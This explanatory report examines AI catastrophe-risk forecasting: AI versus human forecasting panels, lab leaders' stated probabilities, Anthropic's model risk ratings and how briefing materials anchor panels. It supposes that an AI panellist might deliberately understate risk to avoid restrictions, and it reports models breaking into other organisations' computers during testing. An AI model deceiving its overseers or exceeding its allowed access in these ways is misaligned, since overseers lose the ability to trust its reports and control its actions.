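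The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 20 points per question. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 lost by 12 points, so the quality of an AI panel's members matters more than their number.

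In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) withdrew a judgement from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville has since worked with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the results of the Metaculus contests also support the revised view.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes FRI's claim of parity between AI systems and superforecasters. It points out that the superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Newer AI systems answer different questions, and FRI compares their forecasts with the superforecasters' using a statistical adjustment that it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. FRI planned to collect new superforecaster answers in autumn 2026.

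Good Judgment also suspects AI forecasters of copying market prices. They can see the current price on market questions, and an earlier FRI analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters it examined on ForecastBench had beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either, so this is no evidence that people are better. But the market questions therefore can't show how well an AI would do without a price to start from. There is no comparable price for an AI catastrophe by 2050, because traders have little reason to tie up money for decades.

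### Rare, conditional and distant events

Most of the evidence for AI models' forecasting accuracy comes from questions that resolve within months. All 297 questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest concerned events between January and May of that year. In February 2026 Good Judgment noted that ForecastBench's longer-range questions had not yet resolved. In FRI's 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions showed no correlation with their estimates for 2100. If the same is true of AI models, their good scores are no reason to prefer AIRO's 6% to the experts' 2%.

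Conditional forecasts are a separate difficulty. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recounts conversations with researchers at FRI, who had found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, seemingly because the models did not fully understand the concept. The researchers expected gradual improvement, but still thought AI was worse than the top superforecasters at such questions and were preparing a new test. Until its results are known, there is little reason to trust AIRO's estimate that faster AI progress would multiply the risk by 1.42.

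A regulator usually wants to know what effects a policy would have, which even an accurate conditional forecast may not show. FRI is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study whether AI models can tell causes from correlations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to measure the effect of that change, then compare it with the models' forecasts. History can't be replayed this way, but a model that failed in the game would be unlikely to do better in the real world.

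AI forecasters have also been poor at forecasting AI itself. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) by the end of the year, but AI then solved one. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, so matching superforecasters is weak evidence that an AI panel can forecast AI well. A panel that underestimates the pace of progress will probably also underestimate the risk over the next few years.

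Agreement between AI forecasters does not resolve these doubts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. All three may be right, but they could also have reasoned from the same past failures to develop a vaccine and failed to foresee the same breakthrough.

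### Models built by the companies whose risks they estimate

The main reason to consult a panel is that its members have no stake in the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic built all four models on AIRO's first panel, and both companies develop the kind of AI whose risks the panel estimates. FRI writes the questions and publishes the results, but each company's training affects how its models answer. Training that rewards measured, reassuring language could lower the estimates. The estimates could also be too high, because people who worry about AI wrote much of the training text on the subject. Either bias could arise without anyone at the companies intending it.

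Most of AIRO's figures are higher than the human experts', so they show no obvious bias towards reassurance, but the true risk is unknown and they could still be too low. A model's developer doesn't fully determine its estimate. Anthropic's Opus 5 estimated a 1.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 estimated at least 4.5%.

Models from different companies are also not independent of one another, because they learn from much of the same text. They aren't independent of human panels either. A model that searches the web can find LEAP's medians, and if it then gives a similar figure, the agreement provides almost no extra evidence. Lorenz and Fritz avoided this problem by using models whose training data ended before SaferAI published its pilot. AIRO can't easily do the same, because it is meant to take account of the latest news.

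A model could also deliberately understate a risk if it had developed its own aims and expected a high estimate to lead to restrictions. This matters most for AIRO's questions about AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, since the panellists are themselves AI systems. Several copies of one model might all mislead in the same way, and taking the median of their estimates would not correct for this.

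Including models from more companies would reduce the influence of any one developer's training on the panel's result. FRI's selection rule does not guarantee this, because it allows only one model per family but can allow several from the same company. Including open-weight models would let organisers run the same version on their own computers for years. Organisers could also test for favouritism by giving each model identical evidence about a new AI system, but telling it that the system came from its own developer in half of the trials and from a competitor in the rest.

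## Lab leaders' stated probabilities compared with panel estimates

On 17 September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly". The median expert on the LEAP panel later gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. Amodei's figure is far higher, although people usually expect a company to play down the dangers of its product. The size of the gap is uncertain because he didn't specify an event or a date. The figures reported for Elon Musk, whose company xAI released the Grok chatbot, are also far higher than the panel's.

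### What Amodei said in September 2025

At a conference in Washington run by the news site Axios, its co-founder Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom), according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). People in the AI industry use the term, short for "probability of doom", for the chance that AI causes a disaster, often but not always human extinction. Amodei said he hated the term, but he put the chance at 25% and added that there was a 75% chance of things going "really, really well".

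Amodei's two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for outcomes in between. He probably meant something broader than extinction by "really, really badly", or was dividing the future roughly into good and bad. If he meant only extinction, every future in which people survive would count as going really well, including a permanent dictatorship.

Later accounts interpreted Amodei's 25% figure in different ways. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean anything from runaway AI to threats to social systems. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure to job losses and security risks in its headline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists him at 10% to 25% in a table of probabilities of human extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, it wrote that Amodei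 had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and linked to the Axios report. That report doesn't mention decades, and its reference to humanity's destruction comes from Axios' explanation of p(doom), not from Amodei.

In June 2026 Emily Chang of Bloomberg gave another version of Amodei's estimate. According to a transcript by the transcription service Cockatoo, she told him he had put the chance of "civilizational collapse" at roughly 10% to 25%, and asked whether something Anthropic built might cause it. He said he hoped not, and that the risk came from the technology itself and from the many countries and companies able to build it. He did not correct the event or the range. A summary published with the extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), describes him as reaffirming the figure.

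### Leaders who gave other answers

Most other leaders have declined to give a number. The table shows the answers for which at least the year is known. None of them included a time frame for the risk.

| Leader | Date | Answer | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | AI goes "really, really badly" |
| | June 2026 | 10% to 25%, in the interviewer's words | Collapse of civilisation |
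| Elon Musk, xAI | By September 2025 | As high as 20% | "p(doom)" |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | "pretty high" | "p(doom)" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "not zero" | Human extinction |

Musk's stated probability varies by source. Axios reported 20% without saying when he gave that figure, and Shendruk lists 10% to 30%. In July 2025 he said AI would most likely be good, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Pichai said on a podcast that the underlying risk was high but that he was optimistic.

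OpenAI's Sam Altman wouldn't give even a range. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports his reply that anyone with an exact number must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune that the risk is not zero. Her chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also calls it "non-zero" but thinks precise percentages are nonsense because nobody knows, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*.

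Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, comes closest of the lab leaders to dismissing the worry. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that LeCun considers any figure a wild guess but thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Both groups in the 2022 tournament disagreed, at least about human extinction, which they thought was five to six times as likely to be caused by AI as by nuclear war.

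Altman's "very low" could mean 2% or 0.01%, so nobody can tell whether he is more or less worried than the panels. The evidence that leaders see more risk than panels do comes mainly from Amodei and Musk. Leaders with high estimates may also be more willing to state them.

### How large the gap is

If Amodei's 25% covers the 25 years to 2050, it is equivalent to about 1.1% a year, which is about fourteen times the annual equivalent of LEAP's 2% by 2050 (about 0.08%). The table shows how this ratio changes with the deadline assumed for Amodei's estimate, using LEAP's 2% by 2050 for the first two rows and its 5% by 2100 for the last.

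| Assumed period for the 25% | Amodei, per year | LEAP experts, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.8% | 0.08% | 35 |
| 25 years | 1.1% | 0.08% | 14 |
| 75 years | 0.38% | 0.07% | 6 |

The choice of event matters even more, because it can determine whether Amodei's figure is higher or lower than a panel's. If he meant extinction by 2100, his figure is about 8 times the median of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament and 66 times that of the superforecasters. If he meant a catastrophe as loosely defined as in the MIT-led Delphi study, his figure is roughly the same as its experts' 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, which is higher than his figure, though hardly anyone would describe 50 deaths as the future going really badly.

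LEAP's question about a global catastrophe leaves out terrible outcomes that might kill few people, such as AI systems or a small group of people taking permanent control of the world. Counting such outcomes can change an estimate greatly. In FRI's 2023 project, the sceptics' probability of a broad set of terrible outcomes over a thousand years was 250 times their probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

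In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His estimate is far above any panel median for extinction, and vague wording can't explain the gap, because he specified both the event and the deadline.

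### Inside knowledge, selection and publicity

Lab leaders may know things that panellists don't, because they see new models months before the public does and hear about failures first. In July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). LEAP's experts had finished answering in June, so they could not take these disclosures into account.

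But these incidents can't explain a figure that Amodei gave in 2025 and, as Axios noted at the time, had given before. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also wrote that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed then. It would be odd to write this while privately holding decisive evidence. LEAP also includes people who work at leading AI companies, and forecasts differed little between professions in its first three waves.

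Inside knowledge may matter more for warnings about the near future. In September 2026 Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Unlike the 25% figure, this warning has a deadline, so a panel could estimate the probability of the same event.

Selection probably explains part of the gap. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders say they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Amodei therefore runs Anthropic partly because he was worried about AI. A panel that recruits economists and computer scientists will contain fewer people who chose their careers because of that worry. This makes the gap less surprising, but it doesn't show whose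 estimates are right.

Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Fortune judged Amodei's January essay to be both marketing and a sincere warning. It noted that he gave much of the credit for reducing the risks to the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which also sets them apart from competitors' products.

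Several facts count against publicity as the main explanation:

- People outside the companies give figures as high or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, says 10% to 20%. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, says more than 80%.
- OpenAI also has products to sell, yet Altman calls the risk very low.
- Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's claim that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, their public figures would be too low.
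- Talk of extinction may not attract investors. Mark Malek, an investment manager, told Axios for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that he worried far more about operational and security failures.

The timing of the warnings is weak evidence about whether they were sincere. Hubinger's statement came weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares, and many people read it as fear marketing. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that influential figures in AI had been saying similar things for years.

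Anthropic's prospectus gives no probability. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers to investors. Companies selling shares must disclose such risks, and they have legal reasons to include remote ones. The prospectus therefore shows that Anthropic considers a catastrophe possible, but it can't help readers choose between estimates of 2% and 25%.

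The leaders may also not intend their numbers as precise forecasts. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei complained about how people quoted his prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, saying he had only meant to convey an order of magnitude for how extreme the change could be. If he meant his 25% estimate the same way, it doesn't differ meaningfully from 10%, though it still does from 2%.

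### Who forecast AI progress best

Panels may also give lower figures because they underestimate how fast AI will improve. In Todd's October 2026 comparison, superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly been too optimistic about the pace, but only slightly. Someone who assumed that anything the leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months would have done well.

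The table gives some of the forecasts that turned out too low. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
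| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030 and had been accused of believing company hype. But he scored his own forecasts too, and found that they had also underestimated the speed of progress. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI examined, however, came close on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

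The leaders' record looks worse on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions. By August 2026 it had marked three dated predictions by company leaders as missed: Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to fail, and counts those that come true a few months late as misses, so its results are compatible with Todd's. Amodei said in September 2025 that Claude already wrote the vast majority of the code at his own company, so his prediction was closer to the truth there.

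Adjusting for the panel's underestimate of the speed of AI progress would close only part of the gap. If Amodei's 25% covers the years to 2050, the annual risk would be nearly six times as high as under the 5% estimate that LEAP's experts gave for a scenario of rapid progress.

Todd's comparison provides little evidence about how dangerous advanced AI would be. A company leader can forecast test scores partly from unreleased models and planned spending. The risk of a catastrophe also depends on whether safety measures work, how many people want to cause harm, and how governments respond, and running an AI company gives no comparable information about these. Accuracy about AI's capabilities does not always come with accuracy about its effects. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Altman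 and Amodei have both made aggressive predictions about AI progress, yet they describe the danger very differently. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk.

### Harford's objection

The economist and columnist Tim Harford doubts that such numbers are useful at all. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he points out that Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert predictions, which is to define the event precisely and set a deadline, doesn't work when the event is everyone's death. He adds that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a decision, including small talk, attention and reputation.

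He also argues that even an accurate probability may not help. His example is a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without asking what kind of machine would supply it. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the correct probability of doom still wouldn't know whether to guard against engineered viruses or AI systems that resist being shut down.

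Shendruk extends the objection to panels, arguing that combining many baseless numbers only produces one baseless number. She cites the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that people who forecast extinction have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. Their criticism is a serious problem for any estimate for 2100, but less so for narrower estimates that researchers can check, such as the forecasts of Active Site's trial.

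Harford sees some value in forecasts of smaller disasters, which AIRO also covers, because people can observe these disasters and may learn from them about larger ones. His objection applies more strongly to Amodei's 25% than to LEAP's 2%, because LEAP's question has a definition and a date, so people who disagree about the answer are disagreeing about the same thing. Lab leaders could answer the panel's question, which would make their figures directly comparable with its median.

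## Forecasts for the whole field and risk figures for one model

Most panels forecast the harm from all AI systems together, over years or decades. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator reviewing that decision, needs a narrower estimate of how much risk that model will add while people are using it. LEAP's estimate of a 2% chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 covers every company's models, including those that nobody has built yet, so a regulator who accepts it still can't tell from it whether to object to a particular release.

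### Hubinger's two judgements

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave both kinds of estimate in September 2026. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. GDN Online reported that he also worried AI might soon improve itself enough to threaten humanity's existence.

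The two judgements are compatible because they concern different systems. If today's models pose little risk, most of the 10% must come from models that don't exist yet. According to Axios, Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

A low risk now can be consistent with a high risk over ten years. If the chance of extinction is 0.01% in the first year and doubles every year, it reaches about 5% in the tenth year, and the total for the decade is about 10%. Spreading that total evenly would give about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the risk assumed for the first year.

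It is harder to say how much of the later risk a company should count against its present models, which help build the next ones. If releasing a model made powerful AI arrive sooner and so raised the ten-year risk from 10% to 10.1%, that increase would be ten times the first-year risk in the example. Someone could therefore agree with both of Hubinger's judgements and still think releasing a current model is dangerous.

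### What Anthropic publishes about its models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long account of tests and safeguards, with each new model, and a risk report every three to six months. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes these reports as "comprehensive rather than model-specific". Anthropic's fullest assessment therefore covers all its models at once, and each card explains how the new model changes it.

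Anthropic gives its overall risk ratings in words. In February 2026 it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In another assessment, its rating was "Very low, but higher than for previous models". The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates that model mainly by comparison with Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Fable 5's alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions, to be very low, and it found "no new concerning alignment properties" in Opus 5.

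In August Anthropic raised its general rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic kept the new rating in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, with safeguards in place, as "low, but still not negligible".

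Ratings such as "very low" and "low" are hard to compare with a panel's percentages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and leaned towards calling the alignment risk medium. In June Anthropic corrected the summary of an earlier card, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where a later section had "very low". Without numbers, readers couldn't tell how much the correction mattered.

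Anthropic's August report includes estimates for new types of biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the three gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates were 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce. Mowshowitz thought several of the inputs were too low, especially the chance of an accidental release.

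Even these numbers describe a danger to the world over a decade, not the part of it that one Claude model causes. Anthropic wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" for the risk from AI that automates research. It breaks alignment risk down into the probability of a harmful act, the harm it would do and the fraction that safeguards would fail to prevent. It rates these parts mostly in words such as "low" and "very low", so readers cannot multiply them to get an overall figure.

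Outsiders have criticised the arguments behind the ratings. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of this kind. METR, which had seen unpublished material from Anthropic, concluded that the February report did not adequately support the rating. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports for improving transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

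### A worked example

In FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of the yearly epidemic risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when the 2025 biology panel assumed that language models in general had matched a top team on the virology test. The rise therefore applies to the whole field, and an analyst would have to make further assumptions to get a figure for one model.

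The analyst needs two more quantities. Let *r* be the share of the added risk that would exist without the new model, because rival or open-weight models offer the same ability. Let *s* be the share of the rest that the new model's safeguards remove. The model then adds

1.2 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*)

percentage points a year. The table gives the result for several values. All the shares in it are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the panel estimated neither of them for any model.

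| Assumed share that exists anyway (*r*) | Safeguards remove nothing (*s* = 0%) | Safeguards remove half (*s* = 50%) | Safeguards remove most (*s* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.012 |

The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. If every epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the model would cause 1,200 expected deaths a year at the highest figure and 12 at the lowest. People who agree completely with the panel could therefore disagree about whether to release the model.

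Virology test scores give some evidence about *r*. OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists in April 2025, so withholding a new model today would not make that ability unavailable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated version of the test and that its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 0.59. Judged by this test alone, *r* is close to 100% and Mythos 5.1 adds almost nothing. But Mythos 5.1 may be better than older models at things the test doesn't measure, and an attacker might need those more.

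The value of *r* also changes after a release. In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months. If the same were true in biology, a model with a new dangerous ability might be the only source of it for seven months. If that model had no safeguards and the panel's 1.2 points were the yearly rate, it would add about 0.7 points in that time (1.2 × 7/12) and little afterwards.

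This calculation ignores the release's effect on rivals' progress. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's report describes how other developers copy its models by training on the models' answers, use Claude in their research and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible. A company may therefore have helped to create the risk from rival models that it subtracts.

Evidence about *s* is weaker. The biology panel's estimate for safeguards included the screening of DNA orders, which no AI company controls. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reviews what four developers disclosed about their safeguards against biological misuse of their most powerful models. It finds that OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave a reasonable outline and decent evidence, but Google DeepMind gave almost no information. An outside panel would have little basis for estimating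 *s* for a model described so briefly.

Safeguards also fail in ways that testing them won't reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. To illustrate the effect with invented percentages, suppose that filters stop 95% of dangerous help where they run, but that 10% of dangerous requests bypass them. They then stop 85.5% overall (0.90 × 95%), leaving 14.5% of the original risk instead of 5%, almost three times as much. Paid contractors are an unlikely source of a biological attack, so the episode matters mainly as a sign that similar gaps may exist elsewhere.

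### Dividing a risk that developers share

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses "marginal" to describe a type of argument, not an amount of added risk. A "marginal risk analysis" means "arguing that the risks imposed by our systems in particular are relatively lower" given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic separately promises to analyse each threat's "remaining absolute risk", the risk left after its own safeguards.

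Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company dropped this commitment, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would determine how fast the field moves. That may be true, but comparing a model with its rivals creates another problem when several companies do it.

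Suppose developers A and B each have a model with the ability in the panel's question, and either model alone would add 1.2 points a year without safeguards. A's safeguards remove 90% of this, and B has none. If both developers release their models, the attackers whom A's model refuses will use B's instead, so the total is still 1.2 points. The table shows three ways to divide this total between the two models.

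| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk each would add if the other had not released | 0.12 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Risk each adds to a world that already has the other's model | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Average of these two figures | 0.06 | 1.14 | 1.2 |

The first rule counts some of the risk twice, and the second leaves some of it out. The averages of the two, which game theorists call Shapley values, add up to the true total and still reflect A's safeguards. If neither developer had safeguards, each could correctly report under the second rule that its model added nothing, even though the two models together added 1.2 points. The average would assign 0.6 points to each.

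Anthropic's definition is closest to the second rule, but the policy limits how far the company can rely on it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. When a marginal analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Neither requirement settles how much of a shared risk belongs to Anthropic. A regulator that wanted companies' figures to add up would have to choose one rule for all of them.

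### Panel questions about a single model

Forecasts that depend on a named test result come closest to a usable risk figure for a single model, because a developer can check before release whether its model meets the condition. The worm survey also assumed an open-weight model without safeguards, so its estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added damage applies to that kind of release. But neither survey included a question about what would happen if one company released a model that others might soon match.

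A panel could answer that question with two forecasts of the chance of an epidemic in the twelve months after the planned release date, one assuming that the company releases the model on stated terms and the other assuming that it withholds the model. The difference between the two would account for rival models and safeguards, so nobody would have to multiply by assumed shares.

But the difference may be tiny. If the risk without the model is 1.5% and the model adds 0.012 percentage points, panellists would have to distinguish 1.5% from 1.512%, and people judge such small differences badly. Asking them for *r* and *s* directly may work better, since panellists can sensibly argue that safeguards remove 50% of a risk rather than 90%. The organisers would then have to rely on the formula, which assumes that safeguards work equally well against everyone. People with no access to a rival model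 may be less skilled than other attackers and easier to stop. If so, the formula would overstate the risk that the model adds.

The terms of release matter as much as the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public with strict filters on biology and hacking, and Mythos, with looser filters, only to people and organisations it has vetted. A single forecast for "the model" would be wrong for at least one of them. Panellists would need to know who can use each version, what its filters block and how long Anthropic plans to offer it.

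Outside panels would also need evidence about models that the public can't use. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. According to Mowshowitz, it solved 62.8% of a set of problems from Anthropic's own research, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A panel can't try such a model, so it has to rely on what the company discloses, even though Anthropic's staff may already be using the model to develop the next one.

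Anthropic has a procedure that could give outsiders some of this information. External reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive a risk report with only legally necessary redactions, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The policy guarantees them the report and some time for follow-up questions, but not use of the model. It requires a review only if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that level. The trust can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz reports that it did not ask for one of the August report.

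## How briefing materials change a panel's figure

Members of an outside panel can rarely test an AI model themselves, so they work from documents. Besides facts about the model, these documents may include figures for the risk, such as a baseline or the developer's own estimate. Seeing such a figure can shift a panellist's answer even when it gives them no good reason to revise it.

### The pull of a number already seen

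Anchoring is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen, even if that number is irrelevant. Clausen and Welsh, in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, measured the effect in 62 people. When they asked directly for a best estimate, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the numbers shown beforehand, so the anchors accounted for about 7% of the variation in the answers. The correlation fell to 0.02 when they used More-Or-Less Elicitation, which replaces the single direct question with a series of comparisons. Anchors also had less effect on people with more expertise.

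Asking for a range as well as a best estimate doesn't remove the effect of an anchor. *Anchoring and subjective belief distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments in which 1,467 people estimated past hotel prices in Rome. An anchor changed the shape of the probability distribution people gave, as well as its mean.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people from being swayed by a wrong figure either. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then showed them a false summary of the group's answers. Most moved their estimates towards it. They had no reason to suspect the summary was false, and it is often sensible to move towards the average of one's colleagues.

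It is safer to give a panel facts than other people's figures. In a RAND experiment, *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions, received feedback and could then revise their answers. Adding one relevant fact to the feedback made people more accurate and led them to change more of their answers, while adding detail about where the group's answers lay did not improve accuracy. AI panels respond to facts too, since Lorenz and Fritz's panels could predict Cybench scores only when they had descriptions of the systems.

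### What the worm survey left out

To avoid anchoring respondents, Halstead and Righetti removed their own probabilities, and the reasons for them, from the 16-page paper they sent out. They later concluded that future surveys should share the full report, including the authors' estimates. Sharing it with their own respondents would have given them more information and made it easier to find out why they disagreed with Halstead and Righetti.

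The authors put the willingness of criminal teams to release a worm at 4%, while the superforecasters put it at 90%. The authors reasoned that some criminal groups were very likely capable of this between 1998 and 2008, yet none is known to have released a worm that it expected to do damage on the scale of a country. They also estimated that there are 10 to 100 times as many individual hackers as teams. If both have similar motives, the historical rate of attacks by individuals implies a yearly chance of roughly 2% to 17% for teams. The survey can't show whether a superforecaster who answered 90% had considered and rejected these arguments or had never thought of them.

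Showing the 4% would have created a different problem, because if the superforecasters' median had then fallen to 30%, nobody could have said how much of the change was due to the arguments and how much to seeing the number.

The paper left out the authors' probabilities but still wasn't neutral, because the authors chose which evidence to include, and the experts who had commented on earlier drafts may already have known the authors' views. The authors did take some care over the wording of the questions. They twice gave draft questions to a small group and rewrote them after seeing how people interpreted them.

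New evidence can also arrive between rounds. The second wave was meant partly to let respondents react to Anthropic's report on misuse, but its questions also covered a longer period and only four experts responded, so nobody can isolate the report's effect. The longer period alone could have changed the answers a lot. A respondent who gives an event a 10% chance in any three months should give it a 34% chance over a year (1 − 0.9⁴), without learning anything new.

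### A baseline from other forecasters

In SaferAI's pilot, Murray and colleagues gave the experts a 25% baseline for a criminal group's chance of success without AI. Professional forecasters had produced that figure for another study. After discussing the easiest exercise, all seven experts gave estimates between 25.5% and 30%, including the one who had started at 75%.

The answers have a reasonable explanation, even though they look like anchoring. The organisers had asked the experts to take the 25% as given, and an AI that can only solve a seven-minute exercise shouldn't add much to it. One expert wrote that a group with a 25% chance of success probably had the necessary skills already.

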